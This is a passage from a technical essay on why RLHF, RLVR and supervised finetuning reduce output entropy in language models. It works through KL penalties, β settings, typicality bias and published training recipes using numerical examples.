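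This also qualifies a remark by Hubinger and colleagues, who treat mode collapse as a departure from the posterior that Korbak and colleagues describe. A trained model has departed from the posterior if it drops responses that were just as good as the ones it kept, because π* would have kept both. But if the dropped responses scored slightly lower and β was small, the model may have reached the posterior.

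If the reward and the reference favour different outputs, β determines which one the policy produces more often. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one output has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and another has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely under the policy when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In a simulation, the more likely output changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the equation predicts.

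Hubinger and colleagues offer a different explanation of mode collapse, based on the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining minimises the forward KL from human text to the model. They describe RLHF as closer to minimising the reverse KL, which doesn't ensure that the model produces everything people write. GX-Chen and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that the direction matters mainly when a model is too simple to match its target. A flexible enough model can match the target under either direction, and the variety of its output then depends on the target's shape.

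Reversing the penalty to β · KL(ref||π) changes the best policy to β · ref/(Λ − r), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. Probabilities then rise less steeply with reward than under an exponential. For the three outputs in the table, this policy has an entropy of 0.45 nats at β = 0.1 and 0.09 at β = 0.01, compared with 0.27 and almost zero under the usual penalty. Its entropy still falls toward zero as β shrinks, but more slowly.

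### When people disagree

Reward models put a natural scale on rewards. Most training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use this to compare the best policy with the opinions of the people who supplied the ratings. If a fraction p of raters prefers response a to response b, and the reference produces both equally often, the odds of a under π* are

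(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.1 it raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. An 80/20 split then goes from odds of 4 to 1 to just over a million to 1, so the policy gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. The reference has little influence at this β. Even if it had favoured the minority's choice by ten to one, the policy would still give the majority's choice 99.999% of the time. The same formula holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

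Weaker preferences change the best policy less. Slocum and colleagues argue that when a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, the best RLHF policy will still choose one of them nearly every time, but this depends on β and on how weak the preference is. A 50/50 preference split leaves the reference's ratio unchanged, and a 55/45 split becomes 88/12 at β = 0.1. The less preferred synonym nearly disappears only at a lower β, such as 0.01, where the odds against it are about 500 million to one.

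They also apply the result to problem solving. Suppose raters prefer synthetic geometry proofs to coordinate proofs by 60 to 40, but a particular problem needs coordinates. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts out using each method half the time ends up using coordinates in only 1.7% of attempts. Its chance of trying them at least once in ten attempts is 16%, compared with more than 99% for a policy that used coordinates 40% of the time.

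Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty would reduce diversity further, since in their own formula the policy tends to a single output as β falls to zero. Their more specific complaint is that β controls both the policy's entropy and its closeness to the reference model, so a developer who raises β to get more entropy also ties the model more closely to the reference, including its faults.

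### Separate weights for entropy and the reference

Slocum and colleagues therefore give the entropy bonus its own weight, α, and keep β for the pull toward the reference. The best policy is then proportional to ref^(β/α) · e^(r/α). Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. Setting α to 1 makes the policy follow the raters' split, apart from the influence of the reference. In the three-output example, increasing α to 0.2 while leaving β at 0.1 raises the entropy from 0.27 to 0.55 nats and lowers the average reward from 0.98 to 0.95.

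For a fixed β, raising α is like raising the sampling temperature, except that it flattens the distribution over whole responses rather than each next-token distribution separately. A response that was more likely than another therefore stays more likely, whereas with ordinary temperature, small chances of a bad token accumulate over a long text.

A separate entropy weight isn't a new idea. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) described "preference collapse", in which training almost completely ignores minority preferences, and derived an entropy-type term that makes the policy match the distribution of preferences in the reward model. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, add an entropy bonus to a KL penalty. This amounts to the same separation, because the weight on entropy is then the sum of the two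 coefficients.

Matching the raters exactly isn't always desirable, because some of their disagreement is noise. Sharpening filters out that noise the way a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the preference dataset they use, and that researchers think much of this disagreement is random. They found that a value of α between ordinary RLHF and full matching worked best.

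An entropy bonus can't replace the reference either. Without the reference, the bonus treats all strings of tokens alike, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows e^5,756 possible 500-token texts. If e^500 of them are good, then at an entropy weight of 0.1 the good texts need a reward about 526 units higher than the rest to receive half the probability. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that training with an entropy bonus and no reference works poorly when the model learns from its own fresh samples. However, SimPO, a related method that also has no reference, succeeds when it learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

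GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward but not the penalty. They choose a threshold for a good output and pick one good output z as an anchor, usually the one most likely under the reference. Every output y that meets the threshold receives the reward r(z) + β(log ref(z) − log ref(y)). The added term cancels the differences between the good outputs' probabilities under the reference, so all of them are equally likely under π*. With a threshold of 0.8, the best policy in the three-output example divides almost all its probability evenly between the two good outputs, and its entropy stays at about 0.69 nats however small β becomes. The drawback is that an output with a reward of 1 is no more likely than one with a reward of 0.8.

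### Rewards that favour familiar text

The covariance term makes rewards that track the reference's own probabilities especially important. According to *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), human preferences produce such rewards because annotators systematically favour familiar text. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency typicality bias and trace it to findings in cognitive psychology. They formalise the bias, report evidence for it in preference datasets, and argue that it plays a central part in mode collapse, which earlier researchers had attributed to algorithms.

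Neither a better reward model nor more preference data of the same kind would remove this bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument that annotators tend to favour responses that are more likely under base models, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that captured their preferences perfectly would therefore keep the bias.

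A simple version of the argument fits into the formula for π*. Suppose the reward is the true quality of a response plus a small term, c · log ref. Among responses of equal quality, π* is then proportional to

ref^(1 + c/β)

so training sharpens the reference even though no response is better than another. If c and β are both 0.1, the policy squares the reference's probabilities and rescales them. For a reference of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), entropy falls from 1.03 nats to 0.85. If c stays at 0.1 and β is 0.01, the exponent is 11, and only 0.02 nats remain.

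Typicality bias makes the result about equal rewards less reassuring. Responses of equal quality keep their ratios only if they also receive equal rewards, and the bias gives the more familiar one a higher score. Collapse can happen without typicality bias, since real differences in quality are enough when β is small. But the bias explains why RLHF might sharpen a model's style, where there is often no difference in quality to learn. The strength of the effect depends on c and on whether the reference still resembles the text that annotators find familiar.

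### Rewards that are only right or wrong

In RLVR, every correct answer usually gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer also approaches zero, while the correct answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference. He calls this limit the filtered model. It is the distribution one would get by sampling from the reference and discarding every wrong answer.

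In the film-review example, the best policy therefore approaches an even choice between the two good reviews as β shrinks, and it never collapses to a single review. By the rule for partial collapses, its KL divergence from the reference model levels off at −log A, where A is the probability that the reference model produces a good review.

Filtering can even raise entropy. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and divides the other 10% evenly among 100 correct proofs. Its entropy is 0.79 nats. After filtering, it samples evenly among the 100 proofs, and its entropy is 4.6 nats. So in theory, a weak penalty is less dangerous for RLVR than for RLHF, where a reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score.

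At β = 0, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as the filtered model. Any positive β, however small, makes the filtered model score higher. The size of β also affects accuracy. By Dymetman's formula, the best policy is right 90% of the time at β = 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and at β = 0.45 if the base model is right half the time.

Models trained by RLVR often lose diversity anyway, and Dymetman argues that this is partly because a language model may be unable to represent the filtered model. A model can learn to always give one answer by memorising one sequence of tokens, but to give every correct answer in the right proportion, it must coordinate choices across the whole text. If it can't represent the filtered model and β is small, any gain in accuracy outweighs the KL penalty, so training moves toward policies that are accurate because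 they repeat a few safe answers.

He tested this on a toy model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where an output is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses its last token based only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first token directly. Its best strategy is to repeat one token three times. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. As β fell, the trained policy's entropy dropped from about 3.1 nats to 0.04. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on three outputs, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one.

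Dymetman also minimised the forward KL divergence from the filtered model to the policy, and found a policy of the same restricted type that stayed much closer to the filtered model. It was more varied but much less accurate, producing correct outputs only 39% of the time. Here the direction of the divergence does matter, because the model is too simple to match its target. A real language model has far fewer limitations than this one, and Dymetman presents his conclusion as a qualitative prediction. But he reports that when he removed the restriction, so that the model could represent the filtered model, gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β.

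*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives a possible reason for collapse before training reaches the best policy. In its simplified model of training without a penalty, the update an answer receives is its current probability multiplied by its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger update, so its lead grows. The lead keeps growing, more slowly, as wrong answers disappear. A KL penalty opposes this drift, and enough training would reach the best policy, which has the original ratio between the two answers. But with a small β the penalty is weak, and a real training run may stop long before the ratio is restored.

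### Whether entropy should be kept

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, has argued that low entropy often isn't a fault. He reasons that the best action is not random, so a model should give whichever output looks best given the information it has, and in practice training should often converge to a policy with no entropy. If a user wants ten different attempts at a problem, he thinks the reward should reflect that, for example by scoring each attempt as if the earlier ones had failed. He considers staying close to web text an indirect way to get variety. He thinks the KL penalty is useful mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing too fast for the reward model to keep up.

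Korbak and colleagues disagree. They write that they wouldn't want a model to generate only one sequence, even if that sequence really were the best. They grant that in tasks like translation a user may care only about the best output, but they give two reasons to keep a full distribution even there. First, the model's probabilities can express its uncertainty, which makes it safer to use when mistakes have serious consequences. Second, the most likely output is often poor, and methods that compare many samples can find a better one.

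Slocum and colleagues add a reason unrelated to finding the best answer. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the rest split among three other policies. A model that gives the majority's answer 99% of the time misrepresents what people think. Standard RLHF scores one response at a time, so its reward can't easily capture this fault, which lies in the distribution of responses. One could instead reward the variety of a whole set of answers, as Christiano's proposal implies.

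Hubinger and colleagues want the KL penalty for a different purpose. They hope RLHF will produce a conditional of the pretrained model, meaning the original model's predictions given that the text has some desired property. They think such a model would be easier to reason about than one trained to maximise a reward without limit. But they don't insist on high entropy. They suggest mode collapse might even make a model safer, because a model that spreads its probability widely will often produce text no human would write. A conditional of the original model can also have very little entropy. For example, if the condition is that the answer to a sum is correct and contains only digits, just one output is possible.

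## What supervised finetuning does to entropy in theory

The argument's third premise is that ordinary finetuning has no KL penalty to the base model. This is true of the standard loss, which nevertheless contains a KL divergence of its own. For a given prompt, let data(y) be the share of its responses in the finetuning set that are y. The loss is then

−Σ data(y) log π(y) = KL(data||π) + H(data)

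As Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, the data's entropy doesn't depend on the model, so training can reduce the loss only by reducing the forward KL. The forward KL reaches zero when the model matches the data exactly, so a model that SFT has trained to its optimum has the same entropy as the data. The base model doesn't appear in the formula and matters only as the starting point.

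Take the base model from the previous section, which gives three outputs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and has an entropy of 1.03 nats. Three different finetuning sets would change it as follows:

| Finetuning data | Entropy after SFT (nats) | Change (nats) | KL(model\|\|base) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | −0.64 | 0.37 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 1.03 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | +0.07 | 0.07 |

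Finetuning on the first dataset brings the model's entropy to 0.39 nats from any starting point. If the base model had been nearly certain of the first output, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, finetuning on that dataset would have raised its entropy from 0.11 nats to 0.39. Finetuning on the second dataset changes the model a good deal but leaves its entropy the same.

So *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* was right that finetuning doesn't tie the model's entropy to the base model's, but the loss does tie it to the entropy of the training data. If training makes the forward KL small, the earlier bounds apply with the data in place of the reference, and they are just as loose.

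People often call the forward KL used in SFT "mode-covering" because it heavily penalises a model for dropping anything its target contains. That target is the finetuning data, so SFT need not preserve the base model's variety. If the base model can write poems and the finetuning set has none, the loss falls whenever the model moves probability from poems to the responses in the set. Lambert describes the data as a fixed external distribution that can be arbitrarily far from what the model currently produces. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) rejects the idea that mode-covering makes SFT less prone than reinforcement learning to forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on new tasks, because SFT forgot more in its experiments. In a simplified model made of bell curves, SFT could forget less when the initial policy had a single peak, but reinforcement learning forgot less when it had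 several, which the paper considers closer to real language models.

A toy task in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) shows how much freedom this leaves. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so any even digit is correct for an image of a 4. Labeling every even image 0 gives labels with zero entropy, while drawing labels uniformly from the five even digits gives 1.61 nats. Both sets of labels are perfectly accurate, and SFT would reproduce either. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting rather than entropy. SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning when the labels were arbitrary, but less when they were the accurate labels closest to the original network's own predictions.

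### One response per prompt

Most finetuning sets contain a single response to each prompt, so the target distribution for these prompts has zero entropy, both over whole responses and over each next token. Taken literally, the result above implies that SFT should drive the model's entropy to zero on each of these prompts.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how each training step changes a model's probabilities. A model computes a score, or logit, for each token and converts the logits to probabilities. A training step raises the logit of the token in the data in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. If the base model gives three outputs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the training example is the first output, their logits change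 by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, one step lowers the entropy from 1.03 nats to 0.84. If the training example is the third output, the first step raises the entropy slightly, to 1.06 nats, because it makes an unlikely output more likely. Further steps then lower it. In both cases, the changes stop only when the training example has a probability of 1.

Supervised finetuning lowers the probability of sensible alternatives along with nonsense. In an example from Li, Chen and colleagues, training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely in the same position, although nothing in the data suggests that "tea" is wrong.

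Real models can avoid this collapse because they generalise across prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts ask for the same thing in different words, and each comes with one response drawn from the distribution (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). A model that treats the prompts alike does best by learning the overall proportions, which gives it 0.39 nats of entropy on every prompt. A model that memorises each prompt's response has zero entropy and a lower training loss (0 compared with 0.39), so a large enough model will move toward memorisation if training continues.

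The ranking reverses on new prompts. A model that assigns 99.9% probability to the first output, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, has a loss of 0.76 on fresh examples from the same distribution, about the same as the base model's before finetuning. Stopping when the loss on held-out prompts is lowest therefore protects entropy, because that loss estimates the forward KL from the distribution behind the data rather than from the particular responses in the training set. But developers don't always stop there. One of the Conjecture post's authors noted in the comments that OpenAI had reported better human ratings when its InstructGPT models overfitted.

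Li, Chen and colleagues argue that the same loss works well in pretraining because data are plentiful, but suits SFT less because there is little data and each prompt has many acceptable answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the drop in diversity to two failures, both consistent with the formula. A model may neglect rare patterns in the finetuning data, which leaves its entropy below that of the data. It may also forget alternatives it learned in pretraining, which can happen even when it fits the finetuning data perfectly, if those data are less varied than the base model's outputs.

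As a remedy, Li, Chen and colleagues propose a loss called GEM, whose optimum is a flattened copy of the data distribution, with each probability raised to a power such as 0.7 and the results rescaled. For data probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), this raises the entropy at the optimum from 0.39 to 0.66 nats without reference to the base model. But their proof assumes that every output has some probability in the data. When a prompt has only one response, flattening changes nothing, because zero to any positive power is still zero. If the model can memorise its training set, the GEM optimum also has zero entropy on those prompts, and any benefit depends on generalisation or on stopping before the optimum. Klypa and Cherednichenko show that GEM is equivalent to training a temperature-scaled version of the model with the ordinary loss, and they say that in practice finetuning makes too few updates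 to reach the optimum.

### Adding a penalty to finetuning

Nothing prevents developers from adding the missing penalty. With a forward KL of weight β toward the base model, the loss becomes, apart from constants,

−Σ (data + β · base) log π

This is the ordinary finetuning loss with a different target. Dividing by 1 + β makes the target's probabilities add up to 1, so the best policy is

π = (data + β · base) / (1 + β)

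The optimum is a weighted average of the two distributions. For the example with data of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), it changes with β like this:

| β | Best policy | Entropy (nats) | KL(base\|\|policy) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.86, 0.07, 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.175, 0.125 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.54, 0.28, 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

This penalty guarantees that the best policy keeps some of the base model's entropy, which the RLHF penalty does not. The entropy of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of its components' entropies, so at β = 1 the best policy keeps at least half of the base model's entropy on each prompt, even if the data have none. In RLHF, the best policy depends exponentially on the reward, so it can lose nearly all its entropy at any β if the rewards are large enough. In the finetuning loss, both terms are in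 nats, so a given β has the same meaning in every training run.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) derive the same mixture for single tokens in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*. If the base model gives the next token in the data a probability of 0.2, then at β = 1 the target gives it 0.6, and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. They tested the penalty on two models of about 4 billion parameters, using records of software agents doing tasks. On Qwen3.5-4B, the forward KL from the base model fell from 0.073 nats per token under plain SFT to 0.043 with the penalty, and the fit to held-out data hardly changed. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it fell from 0.245 to 0.111, with a somewhat worse fit.

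These divergences are too large for the general bounds to guarantee much. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a KL divergence of 0.043 nats allows entropy to change by up to 2.1 nats per token, and 0.073 nats allows up to 2.7. Models with the same average KL can also differ in where they have changed. Li, Liang and colleagues compared a version with a constant β to one that varied β between steps of the agent's work. The two were about equally close to the base model and fitted the data equally well, but the constant-β version solved 50 of 89 programming tasks and the other solved 59.

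The guarantee also applies only to the prompts and partial responses in the finetuning set, because training computes the penalty only on those texts. Suppose the base model gives each token of a training response a probability of 0.5. At β = 1 the target probability is 0.75, and the chance that the finetuned model follows the training response for 20 tokens is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. By then the model will almost always be continuing text that neither the data nor the penalty covers, where its entropy depends on how well it generalises.

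### Replaying old samples

A developer can get the same mixture without computing a KL divergence by having the base model write responses to the finetuning prompts and adding them to the training set, with β base-model responses for each original response. The expected loss is then exactly the one above, so this kind of replay is a KL penalty estimated from samples.

The estimate is good only with enough samples. If each prompt has one response from the data and one from the base model, a model that memorises both will produce only those two texts, so its entropy is at most 0.69 nats per response, however varied the base model was. An explicit penalty avoids this because it compares the full next-token distributions at every position. A developer who uses replay would have to keep drawing fresh responses from the base model.

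Replaying pretraining data is a rougher substitute. It relies on the base model having learned to imitate those data, so that a passage from the pretraining set resembles a sample from the base model. A commenter under the Conjecture post likened OpenAI's use of pretraining data to a KL penalty in this sense. The resemblance is imperfect because the base model doesn't fit its training data exactly and because the two kinds of replay cover different prompts. Web pages and books contain few exchanges with an assistant. A model can learn to keep its old entropy when continuing a news article and still give nearly identical answers each time it is sampled on a user's question, because its entropy can depend on the kind of prompt.

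### Finetuning on a model's best samples

Developers also finetune on responses that a model wrote and raters scored highly, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret two methods of this kind, STaR and RAFT, as forward-KL training toward a target that the filter defines. When a model trains on its own accepted responses, the target is the filtered model from the previous section, the original model with every rejected response removed.

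Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the filtered model is the closest to the original, in reverse KL, of all the models that produce only acceptable responses. By the rule for partial collapses, its divergence is 2.3 nats per response when raters accept one sample in ten. Finetuning can therefore stay within a known distance of the original model without any penalty, so the third premise is weakest for this kind of finetuning. (As the examples of cheap collapse showed, a divergence of 2.3 nats doesn't guarantee much entropy.)

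An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that the source of the responses matters more than whether the method is called supervised finetuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, in one case by repeatedly sampling answers from the model and finetuning it on the correct ones. The resulting model was as accurate as one trained with SFT on answers from an outside source but diverged much less from the original model, and it behaved much like a model trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If a different model writes the samples, the finetuned model no longer stays close to the original and takes on the entropy of the other model's accepted responses.

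Whether filtering lowers entropy depends on which responses it removes. Huang and colleagues split the entropy of a model into three parts:

H(π) = h(A) + A · H(accepted) + (1 − A) · H(rejected)

Here A is the share of responses that pass the filter, and h(A) is the entropy of the accept-or-reject outcome, which is at most 0.69 nats. The other two terms weight the entropy within each group by that group's share. After perfect finetuning on accepted samples, the model's entropy is H(accepted). This can exceed the original entropy, as in the earlier example of a model with one habitual wrong answer and 100 rare correct proofs. But in mathematics training with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Filtering for correctness would then reduce a model's total entropy even if its correct answers stayed as varied as before.

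### Repeated rounds

Repeating the process with a strict right-or-wrong filter changes nothing in theory, because a perfectly trained model already passes every time. But suppose the ratings are graded, and raters accept a response with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. One round of perfect finetuning then gives a model proportional to base · e^r, which is the best RLHF policy at a β of 1. After k rounds, each on samples from the latest model, the result is proportional to base · e^(kr), the best RLHF policy at a β of 1/k, so repeated filtering has the same effect as steadily weakening the KL penalty. In the three-output example from the previous section, ten rounds would lower the entropy from 1.03 nats to 0.27.

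Entropy can fall over many rounds even if raters accept everything. Suppose a model generates 100 outputs, and a developer refits it to match their proportions exactly. On average, each output's probability stays the same, but chance makes some outputs more common and others rarer, and the model never again produces an output that is missing from the sample. The chance that two draws from the model differ shrinks by 1% per round on average, so for the three-output model it falls from 0.62 to 0.23 after 100 rounds.

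Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for neural networks trained by gradient steps. If entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters along each possible update, expected entropy falls, though entropy may rise in any single step. The matching condition always holds for the simple refitting above. They tested the idea by reversing the sign of the training signal, which made the model less likely to repeat what it had just written. Entropy still fell over the run, even though this penalizes common outputs most often and so might be expected to raise entropy. The theory predicts this fall when random noise drives the decline. Larger samples reduce the noise and slow the fall. This effect is small in a single round of finetuning on a fixed dataset, but it accumulates when each model in a chain learns from the previous model's outputs.

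### Restraints outside the loss

In practice, finetuned models often stay fairly close to their base models because developers commonly train for only a few passes over the data (epochs) with a small learning rate. Li, Chen and colleagues, for example, used three epochs and a learning rate of 0.00002. These settings limit how far the model's parameters move but not the KL divergence, because the same amount of movement can change the output a little or a lot depending on which parameters move. A smaller learning rate mostly makes the model take more steps along a similar path, and nothing in the loss pulls it back toward the base model.

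Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the size of the parameter change could replace the KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting on the digit task. The forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of parameter change explained between 34% and 58%. In some runs, the model forgot a lot even though its parameters barely changed.

Low-rank adapters restrict finetuning in another way. They freeze the original weights and train a small added matrix, which can change each layer's output only in a limited number of directions. But they don't limit the size of the change. A single-direction adapter on the final layer can add 10 to one token's logit wherever the layer's inputs share a common component. This multiplies the token's odds by about 22,000, which is enough to give it nearly all the probability in almost any context. Klypa and Cherednichenko trained their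 models with low-rank adapters, and the range of outputs still narrowed.

Weight decay shrinks parameters slightly at every step, pulling them toward zero rather than toward their values in the base model. Li, Chen and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.41 with weight decay and 0.42 without it.

Proximal SFT comes closer to a real limit on how far training moves the model from its base. It stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once that probability exceeds a set multiple of its value in a recent copy of the model. In experiments by Li, Liang and colleagues, it kept the forward KL from the base model at 0.003 nats per token or less, far below plain SFT's figures, though the models also learned little of the new task. But the copy is regularly updated to match the model, so the permitted changes compound. If each round allows a 20% increase, a token's probability could rise from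 0.2 to above 0.9 in nine rounds.

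## How the penalty is set in real training runs

A KL penalty can keep a policy close to the base model only if it measures drift from that model and is large enough relative to the reward. Both conditions are implicit in the argument's first premise, that RLHF penalises KL divergence from the base model. But in published training recipes, the reference is often a different model, and the penalty is sometimes almost negligible.

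### Which model the penalty protects

One of the earliest recipes comes closest to penalising drift from the base model itself. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise articles and to continue stories in a chosen style. For the summaries, they measured drift from the pretrained model after lowering its temperature to get better samples, so the reference already had less entropy than GPT-2. For the stories, they also finetuned GPT-2 on a collection of books before reinforcement learning and set the temperature to 0.7, which lowers the entropy from 1.03 nats to 0.96 in the three-output example from earlier sections.

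OpenAI's next recipes measured drift from a supervised model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used a reference finetuned on summaries of Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a reference finetuned on demonstrations written by contractors. That reference went through the demonstrations twice, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. It is a different model from the heavily overfitted SFT model mentioned in the comments under the Conjecture post, which went through them 16 times.

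The penalty therefore discourages the policy from regaining any entropy that the reference lost in those two passes. In the three-output example, if the policy moved from the first finetuned model's probabilities back to the base model's, the penalty would apply to a divergence of 0.52 nats.

Anthropic also started from a modified model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the penalty measures drift from the initial policy, which in the 52-billion-parameter runs was a "context distilled" model, one finetuned to behave as if a fixed prompt came before every conversation.

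In some RLVR runs, reinforcement learning starts directly from a base model, and the KL penalty measures divergence from that base model. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and used the same model as the reference. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reference was an instruction-tuned model.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried the original GPT-3 model as the reference, in an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. RLHF had made their models worse at some standard language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, and they wanted to know if a stronger penalty would prevent this. Raising β to 2.0, 100 times its usual value, didn't fix the problem and sharply reduced the reward. They measured accuracy rather than entropy, but the result suggests that even a strong penalty toward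 the base model may not preserve all of its behavior. The training program computes the penalty only on the policy's responses to the training prompts, so it directly constrains only those responses.

What worked was to mix in pretraining. Alongside the RLHF objective, Ouyang and colleagues maximised

γ · E[log π(x)]

where x is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. Apart from a constant, this is −γ times the forward KL from the pretraining data to the policy. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every response in reinforcement learning. The losses on standard tasks shrank, with little change in how raters judged the model. (With no added instruction in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model's entropy on two tests of biased word choice also returned to GPT-3's level.)

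These gradients tie the model to pretraining more directly than the explicit penalty does, so the commenter who compared them to a KL penalty was right about their function. But like any replay of pretraining data, they do little to preserve entropy in answers to users' requests.

### Why developers added it

The idea that the KL penalty preserves variety came from the researchers who introduced the penalty into these recipes. Ziegler and colleagues write that it "plays the role of an entropy bonus". Stiennon and colleagues say the same and add that it encourages the policy to explore, "deterring it from collapsing to a single mode".

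Both papers also use the penalty for a reason unrelated to entropy. It keeps the policy within the limited range of responses the reward model learned from, because the model's scores become unreliable outside that range. Ouyang and colleagues mention only this purpose for InstructGPT. For the story task, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model so that the text stayed coherent and on topic, because their raters judged only style.

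The name "entropy bonus" leaves out the penalty's cross-entropy term, and the two terms had different effects in practice. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty, the policy wrote gibberish, even with an ordinary entropy bonus in its place. During training, Stiennon and colleagues used the variety that the penalty preserved, but in their final human evaluations they sampled every model at a temperature of zero, which always picks the most likely next token.

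### How strong it is

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so β values from different recipes are comparable only when the rewards are on the same scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their learned reward to have a variance of 1 on samples from the reference model. The rewards for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant were both on the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry model, so their β values are roughly comparable with each other, but not with those of RLVR runs, where rewards are usually 0 or 1.

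Recent RLVR experiments cover a wide range of β. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, used 0.001 in their main comparison on mathematics problems, while Shah and colleagues tried values as high as 1. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varies the weight of the penalty on low-entropy tokens, where the model is fairly sure what comes next.

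| Training run | β | Scale of the reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, story continuation (2019) | Adjusted during training | Variance of 1 | Target of 8 nats in one experiment |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 0.02 | Log-odds of preference | Not given |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | 0.001 | Log-odds of preference | Typically under 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics (Tang and Munos) | 0.001 | Right or wrong | Low |
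| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Shah and colleagues) | 0.05 to 1 | Right or wrong | Not given |
| RLVR with a separate weight for low-entropy tokens (2025) | 0, 0.001 or 0.005 on those tokens | Right or wrong | Not given |

Anthropic's KL penalty is the clearest case of one too weak to matter. Anthropic wrote that the penalty "likely has a very minor impact during most of RL training" and might be "wholly unnecessary". At its β of 0.001, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by 0.1, and raters prefer a response that scores 0.1 higher than another only 52.5% of the time. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the same divergence would lower the reward by 2, and raters prefer a response that scores 2 higher 88% of the time.

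At such a low β, if the reference produced two responses equally often and raters split 50.5/49.5 between them, the best policy would choose the favourite about 485 million times as often as the other. Anthropic's models were probably far from that policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as one would expect if training had changed the initial policy only slightly. Because the penalty was so weak, how far the models drifted depended mainly on when training stopped. The paper nevertheless observes that RLHF tends to lower a policy's entropy.

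InstructGPT's KL penalty seemed to matter. Ouyang and colleagues compared human ratings of models trained with different values of β, and found that results were best at 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. But they chose β for response quality, and a value that is good for quality may not be high enough to keep the model's output entropy close to the reference model's.

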